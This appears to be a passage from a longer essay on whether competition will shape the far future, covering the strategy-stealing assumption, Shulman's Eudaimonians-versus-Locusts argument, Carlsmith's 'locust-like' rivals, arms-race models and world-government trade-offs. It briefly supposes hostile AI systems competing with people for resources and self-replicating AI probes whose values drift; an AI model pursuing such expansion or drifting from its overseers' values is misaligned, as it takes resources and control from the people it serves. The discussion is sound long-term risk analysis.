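In Lo and Zhao's model, the people who check AI systems lose out, although nobody chooses that outcome. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers ate worse and were ill more often than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

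A future shaped by evolutionary competition need not be bad. Farming, for example, eventually supported orchestras and printed books. But people who want art and love to last can't count on being lucky again, and writers on the long-term future have proposed three ways to protect them. People who value art and love could compete as hard as anyone until their own position is secure, then enjoy them afterwards. They could agree with their rivals to compete less. Or a government could change the rules so that art and love help people compete.

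### Competing first and enjoying later

A composer who fears poverty could work at a bank for twenty years, save her salary and then write music full time. Until she leaves, she can earn as much as a banker who cares only about money. Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to whole populations in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's way of gaining resources, and so are at no inherent disadvantage. If people hold 99% of the world's resources and hostile AI systems hold 1%, people could split into 99 groups, each with 1% and able to compete as well as the AI systems. By symmetry, people should end up with 99% of the future.

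The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Christiano treated the idea as a starting point and listed many ways it could fail in the real world.

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman considered an extreme case in which two civilisations start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Locusts would have almost no advantage, because the Eudaimonians could also spread at nearly full speed and wait to create good lives until they had reached the farthest galaxies they could.

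Both civilisations would send out probes that build copies of themselves. Each probe would need an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge. The Eudaimonians' probes would also carry an instruction to create good lives later. This might add a billionth to the data, which would itself be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman reckoned that the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts, which is less than the difference a few meteorite strikes could make.

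This works only if the race covers a limited distance. It does, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so probes could only ever get to those within a few billion light-years. Without that limit, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

The probes must also keep their instructions for billions of years. Shulman pointed out that computers can correct errors by comparing spare copies of a file, so they should mutate far less than living things. That protects the file, but an AI that runs a colony also learns, and learning may change its values. If 99.9% of colonies kept their values each time they founded new ones, only 37% would still have them after 1,000 rounds. Agents that don't care what their successors value can skip the effort of preventing this drift.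 One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption compares such agents to countries that lost control of the colonies they founded, some of which became very powerful.

Finally, the Eudaimonians must be able to defend what they win. One of Shulman's readers objected that colonies might have to spend everything on weapons to survive. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large, and that a threatened colony could at least use its resources quickly. The reader also doubted that anyone would pay to launch probes for the sake of strangers' happiness. Shulman thought the Locusts would find it harder to raise support, because a probe that only makes more probes "isn't exactly exciting to rally around". The reader eventually admitted being somewhat too pessimistic.

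Robin Hanson agreed that the plan could work for a civilisation that held much of the frontier from the start, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

People may not have that much patience. After twenty years, the composer may have come to prefer the salary, or lost touch with everyone she used to play with. Love is even harder to postpone, because a father who works through his daughter's childhood can't bring her up later. A civilisation that followed Shulman's plan would give up most of its own art and family life for people who would live billions of years later.

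Christiano argued in 2013 that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the distant future have a reason to gain influence over it. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that this might keep altruism from disappearing but expects altruism to remain a minority value. Companies and governments also plan ahead, and a selfish person who expected to live for a billion years would have as much reason to be patient as an altruist. Tomasik also thinks concern for the powerless would probably fade if Malthusian conditions returned. So patience might preserve some goods that do not pay, but it does not guarantee which ones.

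### Agreeing to end wasteful races

Even if the Eudaimonians kept up with their rivals, the race could use up much of what they hoped to enjoy. In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this and separated two problems that he thought Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* had treated as one. The first is that some races leave every competitor worse off, as when two countries build up huge arsenals because each fears the other. Both would rather spend the money on something else, so they have a reason to make a deal. The second is that good values may lose to a rival that has no interest in a deal.

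A simple model shows the difference. Two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn some of its holdings, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what each burns. Effort set the villages' chances of winning the pasture in much the same way. If both powers care only about how much they have at the end, each burns half of what it owns. They then split the new galaxy evenly, as they could have done without burning anything.

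Suppose one power cares only about winning the new galaxy, so it burns everything it has. The other power does best by burning about 41% of its own holdings, and still gets only 29% of the new galaxy.

| The rival | What the good side burns | Its share of the new galaxy | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to use its resources and agrees not to race | Nothing | 50% | 1 galaxy |
| Wants to use its resources, but there is no agreement | 50% of its holdings | 50% | 0.75 galaxies |
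| Cares only about expansion | 41% of its holdings | 29% | 0.59 galaxies |

A rival that wanted to use its resources would gain from a truce, but under one, a rival that cared only about expansion would have its share of the new galaxy fall from 71% to 50%. Carlsmith calls the second rival's values locust-like. Nobody can tempt such a rival with a future in which it grows less but enjoys more. He thinks holding back in the hope that a locust will do the same makes as little sense as cooperating with a leopard.

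The model may exaggerate the advantage of burning resources. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and, ignoring the expansion of space, saves 91 million years on a journey of 10 billion light-years. Going to 99.99% takes more than three times as much energy again and saves only another 9 million years. Some participants in the online debate therefore think that a civilisation could launch plenty of fast probes with a tiny fraction of its resources. Others reply that sending more ships, or warships to escort them, could still give an advantage to the civilisation that uses more resources.

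Rivals who want a deal also need a way to keep it. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, managed this in the 1970s without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

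Technology could make larger agreements easier to enforce. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. AI systems might prove their intentions by showing each other their code. But technology can also help cheats. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that seemed to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly let one side cheat. With the winning program, an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that honest parties will prevail over cheats.

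### Other disadvantages of good values

Locusts are the rivals that worry Carlsmith most, but he gave several other reasons why agents with good values might lose.

| Agents with good values may | A rival may gain by |
|---|---|
| Refuse to lie, cheat or steal | Doing all three |
| Reject methods that cause suffering or tyranny | Using whatever method works best |
| Have to protect frail human bodies | Having nobody vulnerable to protect |
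| Make sure their successors share their values | Not caring what its successors value |
| Hold values that are hard to spread | Spreading values that persuade people more easily |
| Stop to consider whether they are making a mistake | Acting at once |

Caring about other people's survival can also be a disadvantage. In an example from the online debate, a careful side and a ruthless side compete for control of the world. The careful side values winning at 3, its rival's victory at 2, and the ruin of both at 0. The ruthless side values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. Each side in turn can take a gamble that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither gambles, each has an even chance of winning.

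The ruthless side will gamble if it gets the chance, since a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. The careful side moves first and has three choices:

| Careful side's choice | What happens | Value to the careful side |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 60% chance that it wins, 40% chance of ruin | 1.8 |
| Wait | The rival gambles, with a 60% chance of winning | 1.2 |
| Surrender | The rival wins | 2 |

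So it surrenders, even though the two sides have equal power. It can't copy its rival's strategy, because that strategy depends on not minding a 40% chance of ruin.

One writer replied that this kind of disadvantage matters less once people can make AI do what they want. The contest would then be mostly over long-run resources, where one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. But the writer made an exception for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If vacuum decay is possible, a small group could threaten everyone.

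A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that bad agents can have scruples and vulnerabilities too. Carlsmith admitted that it was a little unfair to compare good values with their strongest possible rival, which people may never create. Another audience member suggested banning only locust-like values, which would take far less control than trying to make everyone good. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values turned out dangerous, but thought people would have to check the other possibilities first.

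A third questioner thought AI would have to serve people to sell them things, so competition would reward goodness. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. If machines that wanted only staples and paper clips owned everything, they could trade efficiently without producing anything people valued.

### Making art and love pay

Bostrom's 2004 paper proposed changing what competition rewards. A government could tax minds that give up art, love and play to become more efficient, and subsidise those that keep them. The tax need not be high. Suppose a mind that works all the time earns 100 and one that spends a tenth of its time on music earns 90. If half of all minds are musicians, a 5% tax on everyone can pay each musician a subsidy of 9.5. Both kinds then end up with 95, and musicians are no longer at a disadvantage.

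If running a mind costs 100, a mind earning 95 could not survive, so the number of minds competing for work would have to be smaller. In the earlier wage example, where four times as many workers each earned half as much, having about 10% fewer minds would be enough to raise earnings from 95 to 100. Half of this slightly smaller population would make music.

Governments already limit competition on a small scale in ways that protect art and family life. French law has limited discounts on new books to 5% since 1981, so a small shop that stocks poetry doesn't have to match a supermarket's prices. Where the law closes all shops on Sundays, a shopkeeper can spend the day with her children without losing customers to a rival.

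Bostrom thought that in the long run only a singleton could keep up such a policy, because it has no outside competitors. A country that taxed its most efficient inhabitants would probably grow more slowly than one that didn't. If two economies start out equal and grow at 2.9% and 3% a year, the faster one will be 2.6 times as large after 1,000 years and about 16,500 times as large after 10,000. The faster-growing country could then conquer the other or ignore its rules.

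According to *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton could be a world government, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, or a set of values that all advanced cultures came to share. It could even be a moral code whose followers favored each other, if the code spread everywhere.

Secure property cannot fully replace taxes and subsidies. A poet with enough capital could live on the returns, but minds that reinvested everything would eventually hold nearly all the power, and they might stop respecting the poet's property. Property rights also don't help a musician who has no property and lives on wages.

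The main danger of a singleton is that a government able to tax every mind could also silence any of them. To stop locusts, it might have to decide which minds anyone could create, and limit reproduction, weapons, new technology and space travel. Carlsmith compared such control to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. He warned that people who call for more control tend to imagine the best version of it, but may get a tyranny or something like an old guild that keeps newcomers out.

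Art would be especially vulnerable because someone would have to decide what deserved a subsidy, and that person might have tastes like those of the Soviet editors who shaped the Leningrad diaries. Choosing artists at random, as Ireland's pilot did, reduces this risk, though officials still decide who is eligible.

A bad world government could also last much longer than a bad national one. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state would have no freer neighbours to show its people that life could be better. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson has suggested that even a well-meaning world government might decay without competition, as old companies and legal systems do. Its departments would still compete with each other for money and influence, so some selection would continue inside it.

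How much of this risk is worth taking depends on what uncontrolled competition would produce. Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might not be completely bleak. The locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with such intelligence. They might also cooperate and keep changing, as living things do. He is less hopeful about beauty. People may admire a gazelle that evolved to run fast, but he doesn't find missiles and factories very beautiful, even though they also do their jobs well. He also doubts that locusts would be kind to the weak.

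Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to restrain locusts, despite the dangers. One questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism. Carlsmith largely agreed, but had warned earlier in the talk that about a century of success is little evidence that such societies will always be competitive.

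### What each kind of protection needs

The three proposals need different things to be true about defence, coordination and the stability of values.

| | Defence | Coordination | Stable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete first, enjoy later | Owners can hold what they win without spending most of it | Rivals need not cooperate | Values must survive the whole competition |
| Agree to end races | Cheats can't win before others respond | Every serious rival must want a deal and be able to keep it | Successors must keep the promise |
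| Make art and love pay | No outsider or rebel can defeat the government | One authority must be able to enforce its rules everywhere | The authority must go on valuing what it protects |

If defence is easy enough, a community may not need to compete or make deals. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Some of Carlsmith's readers expect space to protect its settlers in the same way. One put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at about 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose only around 20% of the future's value. Others pointed out that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets.

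If attack is easier than defence, the Eudaimonians can't survive just by being patient, and a treaty is fragile because one party that cheats successfully can win everything. A singleton would then be the most reliable protection, but also the easiest to misuse, because nobody could escape it. Controlling competition on Earth would not protect people from locusts from another planet, though Carlsmith suspects that life is too rare for people ever to meet them.

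Assadi combines these uncertainties into a minimum probability that competition will determine the future. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that no world government will form. If none does, they think there is a 60% chance that countries will fail to coordinate strongly, and if both fail, a 50% chance that defence will be too weak. Multiplying these gives a minimum of 15%. The true figure could be higher, since a world government might form and still fail to control competition. To get the minimum below 1%, they would have to put each of the three chances at about 20% or less. Assadi therefore thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, but also warns that it may be hard to prevent, because if competition has shaped most of history, people may have less power to stop it than they think.

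AI might make values more stable. People die and their children disagree with them, whereas an AI need not age, and its owners could restore an earlier version if its goals changed. But making values permanent would also preserve the mistakes and limits of the people who held them. If Europeans in 1800 had been able to make their musical tastes permanent, they might have protected the string quartet but prevented jazz from developing.
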